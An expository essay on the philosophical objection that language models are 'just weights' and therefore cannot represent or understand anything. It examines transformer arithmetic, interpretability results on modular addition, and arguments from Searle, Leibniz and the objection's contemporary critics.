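# The "just weights" objection to language-model understanding

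## What a language model computes and what the objection claims

The "just weights" objection is an argument that large language models don't mean, represent or understand anything. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, produces text piece by piece after its developers have tuned it on an enormous body of human writing. Critics point out that such a program consists of numbers that a computer multiplies and adds, and they conclude that it can't contain meaning. The philosopher John Searle made a similar claim in 1980, that a machine can follow rules for handling symbols without understanding any of them.

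People who argue over the objection are often arguing about different questions. Some ask whether any state inside a model is about anything at all. Others accept that some states are, and ask whether those states are about things in the world, such as cities and chess boards, or only about the text the model processes. Someone who accepts that a model represents the world may still doubt that this is enough for understanding it. People bring up the model's arithmetic in all three disputes, usually describing it loosely.

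### From text to numbers and back

A model can only calculate with numbers, so text must first be converted into them. A program called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which may be whole words, fragments of words or punctuation marks, and gives each token a number from a fixed list. The tokens don't always match the meaningful parts of a word. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, give the example of "unhappiness", which a common tokenizer splits into "un", "h" and "appiness", numbered 359, 71 and 66291. These numbers are arbitrary labels, and their relative size has no meaning.

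The model then replaces each label with a vector, an ordered list of numbers that is thousands of entries long in large models. A token starts with the same vector wherever it appears. The New Indian Express' *How AI thinks in numbers* explains that models also need some way to mark position, because "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" contain the same words in different orders.

The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which takes in a set of numbers and computes a new set for the next layer. The basic unit of a layer is an artificial "neuron". As Millière and Buckner (2026) explain in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, a neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a number, adds up the results, applies a simple function (the activation function) to the sum and passes the outcome on. The numbers it multiplies by are the weights. GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, had about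 175 billion of these adjustable numbers, according to The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*.

Nearly all current language models use a design called the transformer, whose layers also include an operation called attention. Without attention, the model would compute each token's vector independently of the others. For each token, the model computes three more vectors, called the query, the key and the value. It compares the current token's query with the key of each token up to that point by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the products. It then converts the resulting scores into proportions that add up to one, mixes the tokens' values in those proportions, and adds the result to the current token's vector.

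Keller and Eisenmann illustrate the effect with the word "bat". Its starting vector might include features related to both sports and animals, and if "baseball" came earlier in the text, attention may remove the animal ones. An objector will object that "features related to animals" already describes what the numbers mean. A neutral description is that the vector for "bat" is different after "baseball" than it would otherwise have been, and that the difference can change what the model predicts.

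After the last layer, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. In Millière and Buckner's example, a model given "To be or not to" might assign the highest probability to "be". The program selects a token, appends it to the text and repeats the calculation on the longer text until the answer is complete.

The weights start out as random numbers, and a separate training program adjusts them. The program runs the model on real text and compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually came next. An algorithm called back-propagation then calculates how much to change each weight so that the right token would have had a higher probability. Developers repeat this across a corpus that often contains trillions of words. The resulting model continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions,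 so they train it further on sample conversations and on human rankings of its answers. After that, the weights stay fixed while the public uses the model.

### A network small enough to work by hand

Leaving out attention and nearly all of the scale, the same scheme fits in a network with two inputs, x and y, each of them either 0 or 1. It has two units in its first layer and one in its second:

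h1 = max(0, x + y)

h2 = max(0, x + y − 1)

output = h1 − 2·h2

The expression "max(0, …)" equals the number inside if that number is positive, and 0 otherwise. Many real networks use it as their activation function. The four possible inputs give the following values.

| x | y | h1 | h2 | output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

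The output is 1 exactly when one input is 1 and the other is 0. Logicians call this function "exclusive or".

No single weighted sum can compute exclusive or. If the output were ax + by + c, for some fixed numbers a, b and c, then the outputs for (0, 0) and (1, 1) would add up to a + b + 2c, and so would the outputs for (1, 0) and (0, 1). But exclusive or requires the first total to be 0 and the second to be 2.

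Adding layers that compute only weighted sums does not help either. Without the max step, the small network's output becomes (x + y) − 2(x + y − 1), which simplifies to 2 − x − y. The two layers are then equivalent to a single weighted sum, which gives 2 for the input (0, 0), where the right answer is 0.

The same thing happens at any size. Engineers write a layer's weights as a matrix, a rectangular table of numbers, and multiplying a vector by the matrix computes all the layer's weighted sums at once. Applying matrix A to a vector v and then matrix B to the result gives B(Av), which equals (BA)v, and BA is another matrix. Adding constants doesn't change this, because B(Av + c) + d equals (BA)v + (Bc + d). One layer can therefore compute anything that a hundred layers of this sort can.

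A common way of putting the objection is inexact. A reader commenting on The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter about AI, holds that a trained model's outputs come from "nothing more than a series of matrix add/multiply operations". Keller and Eisenmann, who reject reductive arguments against AI cognition, also speak of a series of matrix multiplications. If the phrase means multiplying the input by fixed matrices and adding constants, it describes a machine that could not compute exclusive or. Real transformers also use activation functions, and they convert scores into shares using exponentials and division. In attention, they multiply numbers computed from the input by other numbers computed from the input, which no fixed matrix does.

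Language models do more than multiply matrices, but this correction barely weakens the objection. Taking the larger of two numbers, exponentiating and dividing are also operations on numbers, so "just arithmetic", read generously, covers them all. Mir Samreen, a mathematician interviewed by The New Indian Express, estimates that a single response can take hundreds of billions to trillions of calculations, mostly additions and multiplications. The slogan about matrices leaves out only the other calculations.

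### Weights and activations

The objection is named after the weights, but a running model also contains activations, which are numbers the network computes afresh for each input. In the small network, the weights are the fixed multipliers in the three formulas, along with the constant −1, which training would set in the same way. These are identical in every row of the table. The activations are the values of h1 and h2, which change from row to row. In a large model, the activations include the vector for "bat" after each layer, with or without "baseball" before it.

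Engineers call the shares in attention "attention weights", which is confusing here because they are activations that the model computes anew for every text.

The difference between weights and activations affects where to look for representation. A representation is an internal state that is about something and can be correct or incorrect about it, though philosophers disagree over what a state has to do to qualify. Suppose someone claims that a model represents the situation described in the sentence "The cup is on the table". The weights cannot be that representation, because they are the same when the sentence is "The cup is on the floor". The representation has to differ between the two sentences, and inside the model only the activations do. Patterns of activation are therefore the candidates, but this falls far short of showing that they qualify as representations.

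In the small network, h2 is 1 when both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise, so h2, unlike any of the weights, is at least a candidate for a state that stands for "both on". The table also shows that the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) produce the same h1 and the same h2, so nothing after the first layer could represent which of the two inputs was on.

The weights still determine which activations a given sentence produces. If a model retains information when it isn't processing text, such as that Paris is the capital of France, the weights must store it in some form. But a critic looking for something in the model that is about the current sentence would need to examine the activations, not just the weights.

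### How critics state the objection

Much of the argument depends on the distinction between syntax and semantics. Syntax is the form of symbols and the rules for manipulating them without regard to meaning, while semantics is what the symbols mean, including what they refer to. A rule that turns "A and B" into "B and A" is syntactic, so a clerk could apply it correctly to sentences in a language she cannot read. Searle's Chinese Room thought experiment uses a case like this. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes his conclusion as the claim that manipulating symbols is not sufficient for meaning. The popular objection often sounds like the same claim, made about numbers instead of symbols.

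Cal Newport, a computer scientist, gave an early version of the objection in *The New Yorker* in April 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release. He traced the system's brilliance to "the relentless churning of endless multiplications", a passage quoted in *Going Whole Hog* (Cappelen and Dever 2025), a book defending AI cognition. He added that ChatGPT has no persistent state and no model of its surroundings, and that it applies the same rules to every word. He is right that the weights stay the same, but this supports the objection less than it seems to, because the model processes the text so far at every step and its activations change with that text.

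Newport has changed his position since writing that passage. In *When it Comes to AI*, a later post on his site, he still stresses that a trained network is static and denies that it is conscious, but he agrees with the journalist James Somers that such fixed networks can "encode an impressive amount of understanding and knowledge". Cappelen and Dever call people who argue as he did in that passage "Just an X" sceptics, after phrases such as "just autocomplete on steroids", which they collect from journalists, bloggers and some scholars.

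Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, told New Humanist (2024) that the algorithm behind a language model is "just a set of mathematical instructions" for generating numbers from other numbers. She said such systems "don't reason or understand at all". In her inaugural lecture, *In a Mirror, Dimly*, she calls language models "mirrors made of math", which reflect the patterns in human writing as glass reflects light.

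Vallor argues from models' mistakes as well as from the mathematics. She describes models that, when asked how to take a goat across a river in a boat, proposed a string of pointless crossings, apparently copied from the harder puzzle with a wolf and a cabbage. Better models could in principle avoid the mistakes that the models of 2024 made, but no improvement in performance would refute the claim that a model is only mathematics.

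Later statements of the objection tend to be of the second, unconditional kind. In June 2025 Tyler Austin Harper wrote in *The Atlantic* that language models "do not, cannot, and will not 'understand' anything at all", because they produce writing by making statistical guesses about the next word. The word "cannot" makes his claim unconditional. The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* attacked the line the following year. Krzanowski (2025), in *Consciousness, normativity, and intrinsic meaning in large language models*, reaches the related view that the outputs seem meaningful because human readers project meaning onto them. In June 2026 the writer Ted Chiang compared taking a model's consciousness seriously to wondering whether Microsoft Word is conscious, in an essay that Language Log's *Annals of Anthropomorphism* quotes at length.

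These critics do not all deny the same thing. Vallor and Harper deny understanding, Krzanowski denies that the meaning belongs to the system itself, and Chiang is writing about consciousness. Nor do the short statements spell out how one gets from the arithmetic to the denial. The version that reaches furthest down says that there is no representation in the model at all, and if it were sound, a good part of the rest would follow with little further work, since it is hard to see how a system could understand a sentence while no state in it was about anything. In plain form the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

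1. A language model is only arithmetic on numbers.
2. Arithmetic on numbers involves no meaning.
3. Therefore nothing in a language model represents anything.

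## Does "it is arithmetic" imply "it is only arithmetic"?

Both sides agree that a language model does arithmetic, so the first premise of the argument depends on the word "only". Critics use that word, or "just" or "merely", in at least four ways. Some mean that if something is arithmetic, it can't also be something else. Some mean that the arithmetic explains everything the model does, leaving nothing for meaning to explain. Others reason that no single number in the model means anything, so the whole model can't either. Still others argue that because developers trained the model only to predict tokens, predicting tokens is all it does. These are separate arguments, and a reply to one may not answer another.

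### From "it is arithmetic" to "it is nothing else"

The simplest argument starts with the true claim that the model is arithmetic, concludes that it is nothing else, and then concludes that it contains no meaning. Cappelen and Dever answer it with counterexamples. Michael Jordan is a basketball player, but it doesn't follow that he is just a basketball player. A hundred-dollar bill is a piece of dyed linen and cotton, and it is also worth a hundred dollars. An accurate description rules out another description only if the two are incompatible, and the argument has no premise that being arithmetic is incompatible with containing meaning.

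The examples show that the inference is invalid, but they give no reason to think that a language model has some further property, as the bill does. Cappelen and Dever acknowledge that "just an X" rhetoric has more force when our grasp of the further property is less secure, and it is much less secure with language models than with money. A critic can also use the banknote to support her objection. The bill is worth a hundred dollars because people accept it as worth that much, and nothing in the fibres would keep it valuable if they stopped. If a model's states have meaning in the way the bill has value, then the meaning comes from the people who read the output, which is roughly Krzanowski's position. Arguing that the states have meaning independently of those readers would require a better comparison than money.

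The critic can also repair the argument by supplying the missing premise. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025), a paper on arguments for denying minds to language models, gives an example: matrix multiplication is a disembodied process, only embodied systems can feel pain, and therefore a model can't feel pain. This argument is valid, but its conclusion depends on the premise about bodies, which cognitive scientists dispute. Someone who denies that models represent anything would similarly need to name something that representation requires and arithmetic can't provide, and the claim that arithmetic involves no meaning doesn't do this.

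### Content with nothing left to do

A more careful critic says that the arithmetic already explains everything the model produces, so there is no reason to add content, meaning what a state is about and how it represents it. An example from the philosopher Fred Dretske, which Grzankowski (2024) recalls in *Real Sparks of Artificial Intelligence and the Importance of Inner Interpretability*, illustrates the worry. A soprano sings a word that means love, and a glass shatters. The word has a meaning, but the pitch broke the glass, and the same sound with a different meaning would have broken it too. The critic suspects that any meaning inside a language model likewise has no effect on what the model produces.

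Titus (2024), in *Does ChatGPT have semantic understanding?*, makes a similar argument from statistics. She classes ChatGPT as a "statistics-of-occurrence" model, trained on large amounts of unlabelled text to exploit information about which words and phrases occur together. Its behaviour resembles what a person might produce, but she denies that this amounts to semantic understanding. Grzankowski, who says that her argument and his have much in common, holds that a thinking system must handle its symbols at least partly because of what they mean. By that standard, a model whose output depended on word statistics alone would not be a thinking system, whatever meanings one could assign to its states.

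Her version is stronger than the slogan about weights because "statistics of occurrence" could be a false description of a given program, while every program on a digital computer does arithmetic. But the phrase can describe either the information a model learned from or the method it ended up with. A model might start from facts about which words occur together and end up with a method that nobody would naturally describe as consulting those facts, and experiments are needed to find out whether this happens.

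The argument is a version of Jaegwon Kim's causal exclusion argument in the philosophy of mind. Suppose a woman reaches for a glass because she is thirsty. If physical events in her nervous system are enough to cause the movement, and her thirst is distinct from those events, then the thirst seems not to cause it, unless the movement has two sufficient causes at once. In a language model, the multiplications correspond to the events in the nervous system, and content corresponds to the thirst.

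Kim thought that beliefs and desires can cause movements, provided that they can be reduced to physical events. A defender of representation can likewise say that a pattern of activation in a model both has content and causes the output, so there is one cause with two descriptions. Grzankowski and colleagues note that many other philosophers would rather accept two causes than give up the idea that wanting something makes people reach for it. Jerry Fodor wrote that "it's the end of the world" if this idea isn't literally true.

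Neither answer fully resolves the soprano example. The sung note is a single event that has a meaning and breaks the glass, but its meaning is irrelevant to the breaking. So it isn't enough for a state in a model to have content and cause the output. Titus and Grzankowski are right to require that the content also help explain why the state has the effects it does.

Cappelen and Dever try to block the argument at an earlier step, with a dilemma about what the arithmetic is supposed to explain. If it explains how a model understands and answers questions, the critic has conceded that the model understands. If understanding is not among the things to be explained, she has assumed from the start that the model lacks it. I think they are too easy on the critic in one respect and too hard on her in another.

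This criticism is too harsh on the objector because both sides can agree on a neutral description of what needs explaining, namely which tokens the model produces after which text. Anyone with the weights, the input and enough time could calculate the probabilities of the next token, and saying so assumes nothing about understanding. The criticism is also too lenient, because even if we grant all this, the objector still has to show that a complete explanation of one kind rules out another.

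Grzankowski and colleagues set two conditions for showing that a language model does only arithmetic. The arithmetical explanation of its behavior has to compete with the explanation from mental states, so that accepting one means rejecting the other, and it has to be the better of the two. Critics can't just assume that the two compete, because most people accept both a neurological and a psychological explanation of the same human action. Critics usually argue that the arithmetical explanation is better because it assumes fewer things, but this simplicity matters only if the two explanations are otherwise equally good.

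Psychologists' false-belief tests show why "it multiplies matrices" and "it can keep track of what people believe" may not be equally good descriptions of a model. In a typical test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and the reader has to say where Sally will look. The first description fits a model whether it passes or fails, while the second predicts that the model will pass other versions of the test too. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) describes experiments in which small changes to such stories made GPT-3 do much worse. That result counted against the claim that GPT-3 could track beliefs and in favour of the rival claim that it matched superficial patterns, though both claims were compatible with matrix multiplication.

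### Adding hours by multiplying

One small network shows in detail how an arithmetical explanation and a higher-level one can both be true. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to do modular addition with the numbers 0 to 112. A sum that reaches 113 starts again from 0, much as five hours after 10 o'clock is 3 o'clock. They trained the main network, which had a single layer, on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers.

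Nanda and colleagues analysed the trained weights and found that the network turns each number into an angle and then combines the angles. On a 12-hour clock, for example, each hour is 30 degrees, so 10 is at 300 degrees and 5 is at 150 degrees. The network uses the cosine and sine of each angle, which together fix a point on a circle.

| Hour | Angle | Cosine | Sine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 300° | 0.5 | −0.866 |
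| 5 | 150° | −0.866 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 90° | 0 | 1 |

Two standard identities give the cosine and sine of a sum of angles:

cos(a + b) = cos a · cos b − sin a · sin b = 0.5 × (−0.866) − (−0.866) × 0.5 = 0

sin(a + b) = sin a · cos b + cos a · sin b = (−0.866) × (−0.866) + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1

The result, (0, 1), is the point at 90 degrees, or 3 o'clock. The two angles add up to 450 degrees, which is the same position on the circle as 90, so no step subtracts 12.

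The network then scores every possible answer c by calculating cos(a + b) · cos c + sin(a + b) · sin c. This equals cos(a + b − c), so it is largest when c is the right hour. Here 3 o'clock scores 1, but 2 and 4 o'clock score 0.87, and on a circle of 113 numbers the neighbours would score more than 0.99. To widen the gap, the network uses several circles on which the numbers advance in larger steps. Suppose a second clock moves 150 degrees for each hour. An answer that is one hour out scores −0.87 on it, which cancels the 0.87 from the first clock. The right hour scores 2 in total, and the best wrong answers score only 1. The main network uses five such circles.

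Nanda and colleagues checked that the network depends on the five circles by deleting parts of its output scores. Deleting the part for any one circle raised the error considerably, while deleting everything except the parts for the five circles reduced the error measure by 70 per cent.

This network adds the hours by means of the multiplications. An untrained network of the same shape has the same number of weights and carries out the same sequence of operations, but its weights are random, so it should get only about one answer in 113 right. Both networks are "just weights", so describing them that way doesn't explain why only one of them adds.

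The main network also went through a stage between the two, and "just weights" was true of the network throughout training. For about the first 1,400 passes through the training data, it memorised the sums it saw, without using the circles. It developed the circular method over the next 8,000 passes, but it lost the memorised answers and started getting nearly all the unseen sums right only after that.

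The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels of explanation: what a system computes and why, what steps and format it uses, and what physical parts carry out the steps. For the trained network, these are addition on a circle, the method of angles, and the operations of a computer chip. An explanation at one level doesn't replace an explanation at another, and one level can change while another stays the same. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found that an image-generating network, which received its numbers as pictures, also adds them with periodic features and trigonometric identities. By contrast, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites earlier work in which different training settings led networks to qualitatively different mechanisms for the same task.

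A complete list of a network's operations may explain little about how it works. Researchers could read every weight of the networks that learned multiplication on a circle, but the method remained obscure, and the weights seemed to use every possible frequency at once. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces this to the choice of mathematical tool. With a transform suited to multiplication, the pattern becomes simple and shows that the network converts multiplication into addition, as a slide rule does. Millière and Buckner argue more generally that one could in principle write out a whole language model as a single enormous function, but that this alone would not explain the model's behaviour in any specific context.

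A critic can accept all of this and still fairly object that doing arithmetic is not the same as meaning something. Pocket calculators can also be explained at several levels, and few people credit them with thoughts about numbers. Marr's levels show that the arithmetic doesn't rule out higher-level explanations, but they don't show that a true higher-level explanation will refer to content.

### Leibniz's mill

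Another argument starts from the parts. In the *Monadology* (1714), Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz imagined a machine that could think and perceive, enlarged until a visitor could walk into it as into a mill. The visitor would find parts pushing one another and nothing that could explain a perception. The popular objection is similarly that a language model contains no meaning because each of its billions of weights is a number, such as 0.0137, that means nothing.

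Inferring "it is only arithmetic" from "it is arithmetic" assumes that a whole can't have a property that all its parts lack, which is false of many properties. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) gives the example of a piano, which is a collection of hammers striking strings but can still produce harmony. Likewise, in the clock calculation, the pair (0, 1) identifies an hour, but its first number alone doesn't, because 3 and 9 o'clock both have a cosine of 0.

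But some properties do behave as the argument requires. If no part of an object has any mass, the object has none, and a critic may think that meaning is more like mass than like harmony. She would need a reason, and listing numbers that mean nothing individually doesn't provide one, since words have meaning even though their individual letters don't. If she replies that people give words their meaning, her objection is now about where meaning comes from, not how small the parts are. That objection is more serious and doesn't depend on the mill.

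Leibniz also concluded that perception can't belong to any composite mechanism, whatever it is made of, and must belong to a simple substance. Someone who thinks that people perceive because of what their neurons do has already rejected that conclusion. She may still feel that the mill shows something about conscious experience, since it is hard to imagine what a visitor could find there that would explain it. Evidence of representation is easier to specify. The visitor could check which parts change with which features of the input, and how moving those parts affects the output. The visitor might also have to find the right way to describe the parts, since the circles in Nanda and colleagues' network became visible only when they re-expressed the weights as combinations of waves.

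### Trained to predict the next token

Harper argues that because developers trained the model to predict tokens, that is all it does, and it doesn't reason or mean anything.

The modular-addition network is a counterexample to the first step. Its training scored only how well it predicted the token that follows two numbers and an equals sign. The network first memorised the sums and later added angles. Both methods give correct predictions on the training examples, so the task doesn't determine which one a network will use.

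Prediction can also include the activities that critics contrast with it. As Grzankowski and colleagues point out, predicting what follows "2 + 2 =" is an arithmetic task, and predicting the last word of "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" is a task in logic. A model may fail to learn logic from such examples, but nothing in the objective prevents it from doing so. Grzankowski makes a similar point about human vision. On one theory, the brain sees by constantly reducing the errors in its own predictions. Even if that is how people see a cup on a table, it doesn't follow that they are merely reducing errors.

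Millière and Buckner call this kind of reasoning the redescription fallacy, but they have defined it in two ways. In 2024, they defined it as arguing that a system can't model a cognitive capacity simply because one can explain its operations in less abstract and more deflationary terms, such as statistical calculation, linear algebra or next-token prediction. Their 2026 survey describes the narrower mistake of inferring from a model's initial training objective that the model only predicts tokens and therefore can't have abilities such as reasoning. They argue that this inference fails because developers train models further on other objectives, and because an objective that shaped a system doesn't fully describe what the system does.

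A critic who says "it's just matrix multiplication" falls under the 2024 wording but not clearly under the 2026 one, since she has said nothing about training. Assessing the "just weights" objection therefore requires the broader 2024 definition, which treats it as a fallacy to infer that a system lacks a capacity because its workings can be described in simpler, lower-level terms. Under that definition, such an argument would be valid only if the critic had evidence that a system of the kind she describes inherently cannot have that capacity.

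Some evidence could undermine a mental explanation of what a model does. The 2026 survey accepts that the training data and objective plausibly limit what a model can learn, and that mathematicians can prove limits on what transformers can compute under various constraints. It also takes seriously the sceptical claim that models succeed mainly on tasks close to their training examples and often fail when the wording changes, which experiments can test. In one case, the training may well be enough to undermine the mental explanation. A model trained on countless human descriptions of experience would produce similar descriptions whether or not it had any experience, so, as Grzankowski and colleagues accept, its reports of being conscious are poor evidence that it is.

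### The comparison with neurons

Many people first respond to "it's just arithmetic" by saying that the brain is just neurons. If we could conclude that a model has no thoughts because it consists of arithmetic operations, we could also conclude that people have no thoughts because their brains consist of firing cells. People do have thoughts, so the form of the argument is bad. The comparison doesn't show that models resemble brains, since one could defend a pocket calculator the same way.

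Grzankowski and colleagues argue that the critic can either accept that her reasoning debunks human minds too or explain why it applies only to language models. Paul Churchland defended something like the first option in 1981, when he argued that neuroscience would eventually replace talk of beliefs and desires rather than explain it. But on that view language models are no worse off than people, which is not what a critic means by calling them "just weights".

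Most critics would choose the second option and say that brains have something more. Searle thought that they have special causal powers, and others point to bodies, senses, an evolutionary history or the need to stay alive. Any of these might matter, but the critic then has to say what the extra ingredient is, why representation requires it and how she knows that models lack it. Her objection no longer rests on the fact that models do arithmetic. A neural network that controlled a robot with a body and senses would still be doing arithmetic.

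The comparison with neurons also leaves a difference between the evidence for intelligence in animals and in language models. When a crow bends a piece of straw to get food out of a bottle, researchers have reasons beyond the behaviour to think something intelligent is going on. Grzankowski mentions two: crows and people share an evolutionary background, and their brains have known similarities. Language models run on silicon and learned from a vast amount of human writing, so neither reason applies to them. He concludes that good performance on tests designed for people and animals isn't enough, and that researchers need to examine what happens inside the models.

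### When debunking works

People do sometimes credit a system with an ability it lacks, and learning how it works corrects the mistake. Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, imitated a psychotherapist by searching for keywords and filling in templates. If a user wrote "You hate me", it could pick out the pattern "you … me" and reply "What makes you think I hate you?" The rule works just as well with a nonsense verb in place of "hate". If it found no keyword, ELIZA could use a stock phrase such as "Please go on". Once a user has seen the rules, she can explain the replies without supposing that ELIZA understood her troubles.

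Clever Hans was a horse who seemed to do sums by tapping his hoof. Investigators tested him with and without blinders, with and without his handler, and with questioners who did or didn't know the answers. Grzankowski recounts that Hans's success depended on whether the questioner knew the answer, because he was picking up unintended cues from people's behaviour. This refuted the claim that he could calculate, but it didn't show that he had no mental representations, since the better explanation still credits him with perceiving people. Similarly, even if evidence shows that a language model isn't reasoning about a problem, the model could still represent something else.

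In 1981 Ned Block imagined a machine, now usually called Blockhead, that contains a table with a sensible reply to every possible stage of a conversation. It answers by looking up what the user has typed, and it could pass for a person in any conversation of a set length. Most philosophers agree with Block that it wouldn't be intelligent, because the intelligence went into writing the table. His example supports the critics on one point, that how a system produces its answers matters as well as the answers themselves.

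A language model can't literally be such a table. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^94 possible strings of 20 tokens. Even if only one in a trillion made sense, that would leave 10^82, which is more than the usual estimate of the number of atoms in the observable universe and far more than the number of weights in any model. Millière and Buckner add that models produce text absent from their training data. They also note that models memorise some passages word for word, so a weaker version of the charge can be true of particular answers.

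Grzankowski and colleagues discuss an old riddle in which a father dies in a car crash and the surgeon who should operate on his son says "that boy is my son". The expected answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. In 2024, language models kept giving this answer even when the riddle had been changed so that the mother died. A plausible explanation is that the familiar wording triggered a learned answer. People make a similar mistake when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark. Many answer "two" without noticing that it was Noah. The models' error is evidence about how they handled this riddle, but it doesn't show that they can't reason in other cases.

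ELIZA's templates, Hans's cues and Blockhead's table are specific mechanisms, and each supports a prediction that the more generous explanation doesn't. If Hans relied on cues, he should fail when the questioner didn't know the answer, and he did. "It has memorised the sums" is also a debunking explanation of this kind. It was true of Nanda and colleagues' network early in training but not by the end, as they could tell by testing the network on sums it had not seen.

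## Searle's Chinese Room argument applied to language models

Investigators debunked Clever Hans by finding out how one horse got his answers, but Searle meant his Chinese Room argument to cover every computer program, whatever its method and however well it performs. Unlike the "just weights" slogan, his argument includes a reason why following formal rules might never be enough for meaning.

### The original room

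*Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) responded to work by Roger Schank's group at Yale, whose programs answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. Most readers will infer that he didn't eat the hamburger, although the story doesn't mention this. Schank's programs could give the same answer because they contained information about what usually happens in restaurants. Supporters held that such a program literally understood the story. Searle used the term "strong AI" for the general view that a computer has a mind simply because it runs the right program.

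To test this view, Searle imagined running such a program himself. He is locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he cannot read. He follows rules, written in English, for which Chinese symbols to hand out in response to which others, and he identifies the symbols only by their shapes. Without his knowledge, the people outside call one batch "a story", another "questions", and the symbols he hands back "answers". The rules are so good that his answers look like a native speaker's. He answers questions about English stories equally well, but he understands the English.

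In the Chinese case, Searle has everything that a computer running the program would have, and he understands nothing. He concludes that the computer understands nothing either. He allows that understanding comes in degrees, and gives his own partial understanding of German as an example, but he says the computer's understanding is zero.

### The argument in premises

Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, restated the argument for readers of *Scientific American* as three premises and a conclusion:

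1. Computer programs are formal, or syntactic.
2. Human minds have mental contents, or semantics.
3. Syntax by itself is neither constitutive of nor sufficient for semantics.
4. Therefore programs are neither constitutive of nor sufficient for minds.

A program would be sufficient for a mind if running it guaranteed one, and constitutive of a mind if running it were all there is to having one.

Searle's conclusion that running a program isn't sufficient for meaning is weaker than the "just weights" objection. A machine that runs a program might still have meaning for some further reason. Searle says he has not tried to prove that a computer can't think, and he leaves open whether people could build a thinking system out of something other than living tissue. To conclude that nothing in a language model represents anything, a critic must also assume that the model has nothing relevant beyond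 its program. That is a substantial assumption, because a running model also has physical states, and its weights were produced by training on human writing.

Searle's premise that programs are formal fits language models well. The program that runs a model uses the number 359 to look up that token's vector, and it would do the same if 359 stood for different text. Someone who knew nothing about the text could carry out every later step too. But "formal" here describes how one can specify the steps. It doesn't follow that a machine carrying them out has only formal properties, just as the fact that a process is arithmetic doesn't imply that it is only arithmetic.

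Searle's premise that minds have contents is about people, so nobody can test it on a model. His example is a person thinking about the last presidential election. He needs the premise to reach a conclusion about minds, but a critic who only wants to deny that models represent anything does not. If a model's program is formal, and nothing formal is sufficient for meaning, then running the program isn't sufficient for meaning.

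The argument therefore depends mainly on the claim about syntax and semantics. Searle says this claim is, at one level, true by definition, because formal elements are defined as having no meaning of their own. He also points out that a bored operator could read the Chinese symbols as chess moves while an onlooker read them as stock market predictions, and nothing in the symbols would determine which reading was correct.

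Some philosophers dispute Searle's premise that syntax is not sufficient for semantics. Rapaport (2017) argues that it is sufficient, and that a computer can understand a language through suitable symbol manipulation alone. In *Could a Machine Think?*, published alongside Searle's article, Churchland and Churchland (1990) say that Searle can't claim to know the premise is true, though they don't claim to know it is false. They argue that the premise already carries 90 per cent of the weight of his conclusion, and that it assumes the hypothesis researchers were investigating is false. That hypothesis was that the right activity among formal elements, properly connected to inputs and outputs, would produce the cognitive states that people have.

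It doesn't help Searle much to say that syntax is by definition not sufficient for meaning. A printed sentence considered only as a row of shapes has no meaning by definition, in his sense, but the sentence still has a meaning because there is more to it than its shapes. If the premise only describes what we leave out when we consider symbols formally, it doesn't establish whether a machine that processes them has meaning. Applying the premise to machines requires separate support, and Searle's main support is the Chinese Room thought experiment.

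### Doing the arithmetic by hand

One can adapt the Chinese Room to a language model by replacing the rulebook with the model's weights. A clerk receives a list of token numbers, does all the model's arithmetic with pencil and paper, and hands back the number of the next token.

The idea of a person standing in for a computer is older than Searle's article. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* recounts that Alan Turing described a chess program in 1948 that a person could run by following written instructions, without knowing that the symbols were chess moves. In a 1961 story by Anatoly Mickevich, who wrote as A. Dneprov, 1,400 mathematics students sit in a stadium and pass binary numbers to one another for four hours. They learn the next day that they have translated a sentence from Portuguese into Russian. The story's protagonist concludes, much as Searle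 later did, that even a perfect simulation of thinking is not thinking.

A real model, even a fairly small one, can have 7 billion weights, which would fill 14 million pages at 500 numbers to a page. Each weight takes about two operations per token, a multiplication and an addition, so the clerk would need about 14 billion steps per token. At one step a second, without sleep, that would take her about 440 years. She also has to process the question before she can start on the answer. If the question and answer were each ten tokens long and she kept her earlier results, she would have to go through the weights 19 times, which would take roughly 8,400 years. This estimate leaves out the comparisons between queries and keys.

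The clerk doesn't understand the text. She knows even less about it than Searle does in his room, because she never sees a Chinese character and may not realise that the numbers encode language.

Some philosophers think the slowness distorts our judgement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Daniel Dennett argued that speed is essential to intelligence, because a creature that can't keep up with a changing environment isn't intelligent in practice. Steven Pinker suggested that Searle slowed the process down so far that we no longer recognise it as understanding. Tim Maudlin disagreed with Dennett and held that extreme slowness doesn't rule out thinking. For representation, Maudlin's position seems better. It would be odd if a pattern of activation were about a hamburger when a chip computed it in a fraction of a second, but not when a clerk took centuries to write down the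 same numbers. Still, the slowness is a reason to be modest about what we can picture, since nobody who imagines the clerk really imagines 14 billion steps.

### What the clerk's ignorance shows

Turing's chess operator doesn't know that he is playing chess, but his instructions still produce a game of chess. A clerk could do the arithmetic of Nanda and colleagues' modular-addition network by hand and get the right sums without knowing that she was doing modular addition. The operator's ignorance in these cases doesn't show that the process as a whole fails to play chess or add.

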